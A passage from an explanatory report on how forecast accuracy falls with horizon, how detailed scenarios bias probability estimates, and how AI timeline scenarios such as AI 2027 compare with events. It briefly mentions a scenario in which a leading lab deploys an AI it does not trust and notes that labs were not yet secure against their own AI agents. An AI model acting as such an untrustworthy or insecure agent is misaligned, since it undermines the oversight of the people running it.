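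Charles Dillon, in an analysis for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that longer-range forecasts were, surprisingly, more accurate in a set of 47,548 from PredictionBook. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five. On Metaculus, where he had only the site's combined forecasts, accuracy fell slightly, with the score rising from 0.151 for forecasts within a year to just under 0.17 for longer ones.

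The most likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. On a hypothetical site, forecasts of close elections score 0.20 a month ahead and 0.24 a year ahead, while forecasts of whether stable countries will keep their currencies score 0.02 a year ahead and 0.06 at five years. Accuracy falls with distance for both kinds of question. But if most short-range forecasts are about elections and most long-range ones are about currencies, the site's average score will improve with distance. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

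Dillon's figures support this account. He calculated the score that PredictionBook users would have earned if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated. It improved from 0.138 for forecasts within a year to 0.118 for those beyond five years, which means users were more confident on the distant questions, as people are when questions are easier. The mix of experienced and inexperienced users was similar at each horizon, so the difference does not seem to come from better forecasters answering the distant questions.

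Averaging over whatever questions people happen to ask cannot establish a general rate at which forecasts lose accuracy. When niplav tried to estimate how far ahead Metaculus forecasts become nearly random, one curve gave 3.6 years and another gave 75 days. Long-range data are also limited, since less than a quarter of the forecasts on either site were made more than a year ahead.

On both sites, events happened less often than users expected, and the gap seemed to widen with the horizon. Dillon suggests that people neglect base rates when a question asks whether something plausible-sounding will happen. Readers of a vivid storyline risk the same mistake, but that doesn't justify lowering the probability in every long-range forecast, because the participants in Tetlock's study put the chance of border changes slightly too low.

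### Why old predictions teach so little

People have published predictions about the distant future for decades. Muehlhauser looked for existing reviews of their accuracy, then commissioned a new one, and concluded that he could learn little of value from either.

Vagueness was a large part of the problem. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no stated level of accuracy. Another was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. It is unclear whether that description would cover a chess computer or a program that could only pass IQ tests. By contrast, a forecaster in 1972 predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so a reader can tell that the forecast was slightly too high.

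Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 prediction that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, the reviewers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so reviewers cannot distinguish a confident error from a reasonable long shot. There was usually no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult. Few forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy, since even the best-known exercises rarely included a plan to check the results.

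Muehlhauser describes two further problems that better records would not fix. Researchers seldom designed these exercises to show why one method beat another. Past questions may also differ too much from the ones a decision-maker faces today. Tetlock's team wrote its questions carefully so it could score them, whereas many of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts concerned matters that would take too much work to define precisely. Government planners probably have the same difficulty.

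Because of these problems, there is almost no evidence on whether scenarios that describe the distant future in broad terms were accurate. The surviving record comes mostly from precise questions about single events.

### Forecasts about AI

Nobody can yet score predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and earlier attempts give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of failed predictions. The review, which had limited data, also found that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

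The closest thing to a test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and subject specialists spent months estimating the chances of various catastrophes and trying to change one another's minds. By the end, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. At least one group must be badly wrong, but their disagreement alone doesn't show which one.

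The tournament also included questions about AI progress over the next few years, and the institute scored several of them in 2025. On three tests of AI models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10 per cent to the results that occurred, and specialists about 25 per cent. For an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Both groups had expected much slower progress, even though they were forecasting less than three years ahead and some of the forecasters had excellent records on other subjects. The four results reflect the same surge in AI capabilities, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones, and they are not evidence of who is right about 2100.

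Surveys of AI researchers show how unstable the longer estimates are. In 2022 the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the median was 2047. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 between the surveys, a period in which the release of ChatGPT changed many people's view of the field. Large revisions can be reasonable, since forecasters ought to respond to news. But a planner who had based a 30-year programme on the 2060 date would have found a year later that the median forecast fell before the programme's end.

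The wording of the question mattered even more. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2023 survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than its median for high-level machine intelligence. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt, so slow adoption cannot explain the gap. Part of the apparent uncertainty about a distant date is therefore uncertainty about what the question means, which is similar to the vagueness that concerned Muehlhauser.

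The Forecasting Research Institute polled another panel in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The 2023 survey asked about a different milestone, so comparing the two does not show whether expectations have changed. The 2026 panel's dates are 24 and 21 years away, within the range that forecasters have tended to choose in every era. That could be a coincidence, and the panel may be right, but nobody can score the answers for many years unless the milestone arrives early.

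Other methods give much earlier dates. The median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, though the site's definition is easier to meet than many others. They find that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they trust this shared trend more than any particular year. Forecasters read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

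Good scores on near-term questions can show who forecasts well over a few months, but they cannot settle these disagreements. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, another comparison (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

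The Metaculus questions ran from May to August, so this result doesn't show how accurate forecasts over five or ten years would be. It could still help planners who use short horizons. Bots can revise thousands of forecasts a day at low cost, which would let the official update her estimate of the risk of an attack on the hospitals as new software flaws are found. No current model has a ten-year forecasting record, and developers will probably replace each model long before it could have one.

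Tests of AI progress also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues describe a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which a leading model scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and another reached 86 per cent in 2023, close to human experts. After that, most leading models scored near the top, so the test could barely distinguish them. A forecast of scores for 2030 would have used a measure that stopped being informative years earlier. Developers may also train models on the test questions, by accident or design, so that a rising score no longer reflects broader ability.

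Models that derive a date from computing power depend on quantities such as how much computation the human brain performs. Estimates of such quantities differ by several orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues also found little independent testing of the most influential models. They consider the growth of computing power itself a much more robust signal, since the amount of computing power used to train leading models has risen roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

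Predicting what that computing power will enable is harder. The length of software task that AI can finish, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would have risen from 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 39 minutes by February 2026, but METR recorded 12 hours. A planner who extended the long-run trend would have correctly predicted growth but greatly underestimated its speed, even over less than two years.

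### How fast accuracy falls

The scores from Tetlock's study allow a rough estimate, for slow-moving subjects, of how much of the base-rate strategy's error forecasters removed. On borders, they removed about 36 per cent at ten years and 12 per cent at 25. Nuclear specialists removed about 67 per cent at ten years and 50 per cent at 25. The published scores have only two decimal places, so these percentages could easily be several points out. They also understate what the forecasters knew, because the base-rate strategy uses frequencies that nobody could have known in advance.

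Between ten and 25 years, border forecasters lost about 7 per cent of their remaining advantage each year, and nuclear specialists about 2 per cent. Both rates are far below the 30 per cent in the official's model. But each of these forecasts concerned a single event, while her specific measure may depend on several details at once. If the chance of getting each of four independent details right fell by 7 per cent a year, the chance of getting all four right would fall by about 25 per cent, since 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. This is only an illustration, because the share of error removed is not the same as the chance of being right, but it shows how an outline could stay useful for a decade while a storyline about the same subject went out of date in a few years.

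Forecast accuracy declines faster for events that depend on a few people's decisions, and regular forecasters may be of little use on these a year ahead. AI capabilities are hard to classify, because their main input grows steadily but the results have surprised good forecasters within two or three years. No one has measured how quickly accuracy declines for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

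Because of these differences, the official doesn't need a single horizon for her whole plan. She could reasonably act on a forecast of whether a dozen hospitals will still share software in eight years, since that changes slowly. But a forecast of which AI tool criminals will use against them may not stay accurate until the end of next year.

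## Experiments on how detailed scenarios affect judgement

Forecasters in tournaments usually answer a bare question with a deadline, while planners often read or write a story first. The story can change both the probability they give to an event and the plan they choose. Experiments since the 1980s suggest that stories often worsen probability estimates but sometimes improve plans.

### How a plausible cause raises an estimate

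In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone breaks the conjunction rule, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

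Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted their own answer. The mention of Poland may also have alerted the second group to a route that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low. An official who asks for the probability of "a hospital IT outage" without naming any causes could get an underestimate for the same reason.

That explanation does not work when people see both versions at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the more detailed option. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent in a group of 90. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the link between the details. Adding a motive had a similar effect when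 students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation. Only 23 per cent thought the suspect was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict, but 50 per cent did when the killing was "to prevent him from talking to the police".

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people judge how likely a cause and its effect are to happen together, they start from the chance of the effect if the cause happens, and adjust too little for the chance that the cause won't happen. Suppose criminals have a 4 per cent chance of using an AI agent to break into the hospitals' software, and 20 per cent of such break-ins would cause a ten-day outage. The chance of both is 0.8 per cent. A reader who has just followed the attack step by step may start at 20 per cent and not adjust all the way down to 0.8 per cent.

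The distortion varied in size. On average, 245 students gave a probability of 2.2 per cent to a deadly North American flood in 1983 and 3.1 per cent to one that followed a Californian earthquake. The forecasters in Istanbul gave 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption and 0.36 per cent to the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman thought the oil effect was relatively small because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. Naming a cause probably raises an estimate most when the cause is plausible and the reader had not thought of it, as in many AI threat scenarios.

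Stories also make it easy to overlook the risk of failure when there are many possible causes, each of them unlikely. If a backup plan has 20 small weaknesses, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of stopping it, it will fail about a third of the time. A story about any one of these weaknesses doesn't make failure seem likely, while a smooth account of the plan working is easy to believe.

Asking for counts instead of percentages is a partial remedy. When 147 students estimated percentages, 65 per cent of them gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. Tversky and Kahneman found that such errors were much rarer when they asked how many men out of a given number fitted each description. The official could ask her analysts to imagine 1,000 versions of next year and say how many include an outage, then how many of those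 involve an AI agent.

### Splitting the future into stories

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a related problem that he found when he gave political experts scenario exercises. The exercises divided a broad possibility into more specific stories, a process that psychologists call unpacking. In one story about Canada, Quebec became independent and the other provinces then drifted apart. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2006), Tetlock writes that the "images are vivid, the plotlines plausible", and that people struggle to keep all the other possibilities in view. The experts assigned a probability to each new story without lowering their other estimates enough, so their probabilities for all the possible futures added up to more than 100 per cent.

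The official could easily do the same. Suppose she puts the chance of a long laboratory outage next year at 20 per cent, and the chance of none at 80 per cent. She then reads a vivid page about each of five possible causes and gives each one 8 per cent. If no two can happen in the same year, the chance of an outage is now 40 per cent. Adding the 80 per cent chance of no outage gives 120 per cent, so something is wrong, but she can't tell from the total which figure to change. Scaling everything down gives a 33 per cent chance of an outage. But her original 20 per cent may have been right, or the stories may have reminded her of real dangers and 40 per cent may be closer.

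Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained most events with one big theory, and "foxes" if they combined many smaller ideas. Foxes usually forecast better, but in the scenario exercises, foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors, according to Caplan's summary. They probably knew enough to make each story convincing and were willing to take it seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd stories. A planning team of open-minded AI specialists may therefore need the arithmetic check more than most teams.

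The exercises also made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against the exercises than the totals above 100 per cent, which are wrong whatever happens. Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by little more than one percentage point, and a different result might have made the same forecasts look accurate.

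Scenario training can improve forecasts if it teaches people to avoid this mistake. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development (Collins, *Better forecasting*). The scenario course taught them to make the probabilities of all options add up to 100 per cent, question assumptions, identify causes, and consider the best and worst cases. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies in which this kind of training significantly improved Brier scores. Because the course combined storytelling with lessons in probability, the storytelling's contribution is unknown.

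Little can be learned from scenarios that people write without such lessons, as their own study shows. In December 2015, 40 Turkish students brainstormed what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Their first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, of which 44 per cent came true. The study had no comparison group, and 78 per cent of the forecasts were general, such as that other countries were helping Syria. Accuracy varied with whether a forecast named a cause, but the students chose which forecasts to explain, so the difference doesn't show how adding a cause would affect accuracy.

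### One scenario or several

A single scenario can anchor people's judgement, even on decisions that last for decades. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran day-long workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, planners and other experts assessed real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. They were each randomly assigned to one of three or four detailed scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts worked with their own scenario first and saw the others after lunch.

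At an ocean port, experts changed 71 per cent of 404 judgements after using one scenario, either reversing their recommendation or becoming more or less sure of it. Across all investments, 47 per cent of the changes favoured the investment and 53 per cent went against it. When the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, 63 per cent of the changes favoured it, and when it was wasteful, 69 per cent went against it.

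The method itself produces some of this effect, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful. The study also had no control group to show how many answers people would have changed anyway if asked twice. Still, the results suggest that advice on a 30-year investment can depend on which scenario an expert happens to receive.

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, found that the usual remedy of adding scenarios that point in other directions can make forecasts worse. They gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for six mobile phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. Some students saw only the figures, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

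| Information | Students | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from their production plans (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 23 | 16.9 | 665 |
| Figures and two mild scenarios | 23 | 24.3 | 628 |
| Figures and two strong scenarios | 22 | 23.4 | 643 |

The mild pair of scenarios raised the average error by 44 per cent, or about one standard deviation, a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. Statistical software using only the sales figures had an average error of 10.7. The students already gave too much weight to the latest week's sales, and the scenarios made this worse. Goodwin and colleagues infer that readers paid attention to the scenario that agreed with the latest movement in sales and discounted the other.

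However, the experiment's design put scenarios at a disadvantage. The researchers generated the sales figures by adding random noise to a constant average of 125 units, so stories about good reviews or a dispute with a supplier carried no information about the correct answer. The study shows that irrelevant stories can distract forecasters, but it did not test whether a well-informed account of a real supplier dispute would help.

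In two other experiments, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts, even though a forecast for a bad year should not depend on whether the forecaster has just read about a good one.

Using several scenarios does not reliably correct overconfidence. Phadnis and colleagues cite an experiment by Paul Schoemaker in which MBA students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, and another by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek in which psychology students became more confident than a control group. In Phadnis and colleagues' own port study, average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (Önkal, Sayim and Gönül, 2013) compared the effects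 of a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both together and none, and found that confidence rose when people had scenarios. In the sales experiment, 402 of 408 answers implied too little variation in demand, and scenarios did not measurably reduce this error.

### Why plans can improve while estimates get worse

Most of the results that favor scenarios come from experiments about choices. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional strategic planning tools did, but the students judged that quality themselves, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. People can be wrong about what helps them. The students in the sales experiment rated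 the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, although their forecasts were worse. Meissner and Wulf's finding on framing bias is therefore more convincing than their finding on decision quality.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using software that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Participants who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to pick strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainties, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

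This may explain much of the apparent conflict. A vivid worst case attracts attention, which can inflate estimates of its probability and also lead planners to choose an option that would survive it. Herman Kahn, a futurist known for his scenarios of nuclear war, said that scenarios provide "ersatz experience", a phrase that Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) repeats. Real experience has the same limits as a scenario, since someone who has worked through one hospital outage knows which supplies run out first but has learned little about how often outages happen.

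Scenarios are also supposed to lead people to consider more options. Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, which describes the fisheries project, proposes that scenario planning helps people design additional and adaptive options. Gong and colleagues found that both groups explored the available options in similar ways, so the scenarios changed which option people preferred more than how widely they searched. The groups may have searched similarly because their software encouraged everyone to look at many options.

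Phadnis and colleagues found a similar change in preferences at a federal transport agency. Before the workshop, 27 experts recommended the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, in 65 per cent of their 351 answers. After they had worked with several scenarios, this fell to 50 per cent, and support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The experts could see from the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was, and there was again no control group. Each expert gave about 13 answers, but the statistical tests treated the answers as independent and so overstate how certain the result is. The change is still large enough to take seriously.

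An inflated probability can do harm even when the choice of strategy improves. Suppose a defence costs the equivalent of 10 units of harm and would prevent 100 units if a certain attack came. If the true probability of the attack is 5 per cent, the defence prevents 5 units on average and isn't worth buying. But if a storyline raises the official's estimate by the same factor as in the Polish example, she will put the probability at about 17 per cent and buy the defence. She could reduce this risk by collecting probability estimates before anyone reads the storyline, then using the storyline only to look for gaps in the plan. If it reveals a cause that the forecasters had missed, they can revise their estimates and check that they still add up to 100 per cent.

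### From experiments to planning departments

Most of these participants were students who worked alone for a short time and had little at stake. Government teams have weeks, colleagues who can check their arithmetic, and the power to ask for more information. This should help them catch some mistakes, but the results from the analysts in Istanbul and Tetlock's specialists show that expertise alone is not enough to prevent the bias. The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of the bias in planning departments than to its size.

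Working in an organisation can also add biases. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first saw real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views dramatically changed how they saw the future and what scenarios they developed. Whoever prepares the briefing pack for a government workshop may therefore influence its scenarios before the discussion starts. That person could give two teams different packs and see which conclusions both teams reach.

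Evidence from working companies is harder to interpret. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) found that participants at four companies tended to make decisions more intuitively after scenario planning, but this does not show that their decisions improved. Intuition may help a manager respond quickly in a crisis, but it also misled the students who answered the heart-attack question.

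Even if scenarios improve judgement, they may have no effect on policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of evaluations of scenario work, found that well-made scenarios can fail if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, or are not properly integrated into the organisation's work. Phadnis and colleagues note that their experts were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas companies such as Shell use them continually.

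The experiments say even less about distance. Each studied a particular horizon, and none set out to vary detail and horizon separately.

| Experiment | How far ahead | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues, product sales | One week | No scenarios, two mild ones or two strong ones |
| Wicke and colleagues, refugee ban | Six months | Nothing; everyone did the same task |
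| Tversky and Kahneman, diplomatic crisis | The following calendar year | An outcome with or without a cause |
| Phadnis and colleagues, transport investments | 30 years | Answers before and after one scenario, then several |

Comparing the rows cannot isolate the effect of distance, because the tasks, participants and measures also differ. Phadnis and colleagues found that experts at the port who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37 per cent of the time after using one scenario, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. People are usually less certain about distant events, so a detailed storyline about 2035 might influence them more than one about next year, even though its details are less likely to come true.

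Researchers could run an inexpensive version of the four-way test of detail and distance without waiting for real emergencies. They could set the hospital threat one or eight years ahead, compare the planners' probability estimates, and have independent judges score the plans against emergencies the planners had not seen. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 128 people to detect an overall effect of detail of half a standard deviation, and about 512 to detect a difference of that size between the effect of detail for near threats and its effect for distant ones.

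## Published AI scenarios compared with events

Some published AI scenarios are now old enough to compare with events. The comparison tests how accurate long, detailed stories are outside an experiment and which parts fail first. The AI Futures Project has the most useful record, because it publishes stories with dates and numbers and then grades them itself. Two other groups, a Brussels think tank and the British government's science office, have published sets of contrasting futures, which are much harder to grade.

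### The case for a single detailed story

The AI Futures Project writes storylines partly to invite disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style, hoped the story would either make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible or get critics to say exactly where they disagreed. Critics can test a dated claim, such as that AI will automate coding in early 2026, more easily than a vague one like "AI will change everything".

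The team tests policies through scenario scrutiny, which means repeatedly asking what happens next. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may find, when they try to write the story, that they don't know who would vote on what. A government that plans to retrain office workers, as in earlier waves of automation, has to write down which jobs they would move to and how long AI would take to learn those jobs too. The AI Futures Project also quotes the writer Gwern, who doubts that people who want the United States to beat China to human-level AI have decided what it should do after winning. With a year's lead, the country could hack Chinese AI programmes, sell China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth.

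The project compares a storyline to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A good blueprint doesn't earn the firm the contract, but it helps the client reject unrealistic designs.

The same essay acknowledges several drawbacks of scenarios. A story follows one path, so readers can't tell which parts the writers firmly believe and which they guessed, and adding probabilities ("Then, with 38% probability") would make the narrative awkward. A busy minister can read a list of principles faster. Writing concretely may also make writers more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over. For a small policy, the essay suggests asking how much the writer had to change the expected story before the policy made any difference. This check is useful for the hospital official, since a defence that matters only after large changes to the story probably protects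 against an unlikely attack.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, without a particular ending in mind. They began with the months up to mid-2025, continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Writing in this order keeps each step consistent with the ones before it, but it also carries any early mistake through to the end. After finishing the ending in which the race between companies continues, they wrote a more hopeful branch, in which development slows, from roughly the same starting point. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

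Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to correct them. The year 2027 had been the team's most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to 2026, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and 45 per cent to all later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029 because that is when the cumulative chance first passes one half.

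The story's main milestone, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, arrives in March 2027. The team's forecasting model gave December 2028, and Lifland's median was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected the milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. A planner who read only the story would not have known about this disagreement.

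### A story from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an earlier, less elaborate scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *AI 2027* credits it with correctly predicting four developments: models that write out their reasoning step by step, the use of more computing power to answer each question, sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

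The prediction of export controls is probably the most impressive of these, because it depended on a political decision, while the cost of training runs followed more directly from a trend in spending. Alexander called Kokotajlo's accuracy over this period "eerie" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he is a collaborator and not an independent judge.

The author's own team chose the four successes afterwards, and it says the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong. Nobody can work out a success rate without a full count of the scenario's claims. Persuasion is one area where events have been milder than the forecasters expected. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, a member of the team has acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

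### Grades for 2025 and 2026

The later story is easier to judge because the team extracted and checked its numerical claims. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gives a pace for each number, where 1 means that the world moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. Most of the claims without numbers were on schedule.

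The table combines that grading with a second one from August 2026, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Claim in the story | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them | OpenAI promoted its agent in July 2025 with a travel booking, and agents struggled to find users | Hit |
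| Coding agents start to transform programming in 2025 | One coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September | Hit |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Hit, slightly low |
| AI scores 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | The best score was 74.5 per cent | Miss |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October | Late |
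| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | The gap was two months at most | Miss |
| Companies automate coding in early 2026 | The authors judged this section "very on-point" | Hit |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of this | Miss |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months | Hit |
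| The leading company's security can stop criminal groups and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents | Miss |

Some of the story's correct predictions were easy to make. It explained at length how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the AI Futures Project concedes they were already doing when it published the story. Most of the claims about 2025 also concerned events less than nine months away.

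The best score on the software repair test was 72 per cent when the team made its forecast. The team predicted a rise of 13 points, but the score rose by only 2.5. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88 per cent on the same test by the end of the year, and the result was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, and the story's expectations for the market were too low as well.

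The overall grade depends on how the team averages the 15 numerical predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. Averaging within each category first gives a pace of 0.58 to 0.66, while treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The team reasonably prefers to group them because computing power is an indirect measure of what AI can do. At a pace of 0.65, events take about 50% longer than in the story, and at 0.75 they take a third longer.

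By August 2026 the team put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9. Part of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which were one of the scenario's worst results. Dropping them makes sense for an estimate of current progress, though it means the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found the claims for mid-2025 substantially right and progress only about a month late. However, the scenario had been published only that April, so an event predicted four months ahead that took five months came at 0.8 times the predicted pace, which is close to the team's own figures.

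### Pace and plot

The AI Futures Project uses these grades to adjust its dates. If the world has moved at pace *p* since publication in early April 2025, or 2025.25, an event that the story places at date *d* should arrive at

2025.25 + (*d* − 2025.25) / *p*.

An event set at the start of 2027 in the story would then arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 0.75, and in early 2028 at a pace of 0.6.

Judging a scenario by its pace assumes that it predicted the right events and got only their speed wrong. That makes the scenario hard to refute, because any delay can be counted as a slower pace. Checking whether events happened in the predicted order is a stricter test. Results on that test are mixed. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, valuations fell behind it, and the predicted consolidation of China's AI industry by its government has not happened.

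Errors in a scenario's plot can matter more to a planner than errors in its speed, because they can lead the planner to prepare the wrong remedy. In the 2027 chapters, the leading American company has an AI it doesn't trust, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. The American company must either keep using the AI or give up its lead. According to the grades so far, the rivals that close are American. If that continues, the leading company could face the same dilemma, but it and its rivals would answer to one government, which could restrain them all with a domestic law. A treaty with China would be less urgent, though still useful once Chinese companies caught up.

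### Objections to the timeline model

The story's dates came with a separate forecasting model, whose weaknesses are more serious than a late valuation. The original version extrapolated from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can finish. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length would count as a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of task length should take less time than the last.

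An invented example shows how much that second assumption affects the forecast. Suppose AI can finish tasks that take a person one day, and the first doubling takes six months. A task that takes a person about a working year is eight doublings away, so AI reaches it in four years if every doubling takes equally long. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, AI reaches it in under three years, and after five years it can finish tasks of any finite length. A modeller can therefore produce a dramatic date mainly by choosing how much shorter each doubling is than the last.

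The team also published a graph with an error. Real progress in task length through 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original graph, which made the story look about 50 per cent too fast. The same progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve that the model actually produced for the story's timeline, which made the story look almost exactly right.

The team replied by adding two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated in August that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mark the automation of coding. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21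 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

Uplift has a clearer endpoint than task length, but it is hard to measure. Estimates from surveys of Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If uplift had been 1.2 in August instead of 2, Kokotajlo's other figures would imply that coding is automated almost a year later.

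Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave roughly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method and, according to the update, may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Dates that moved in both directions

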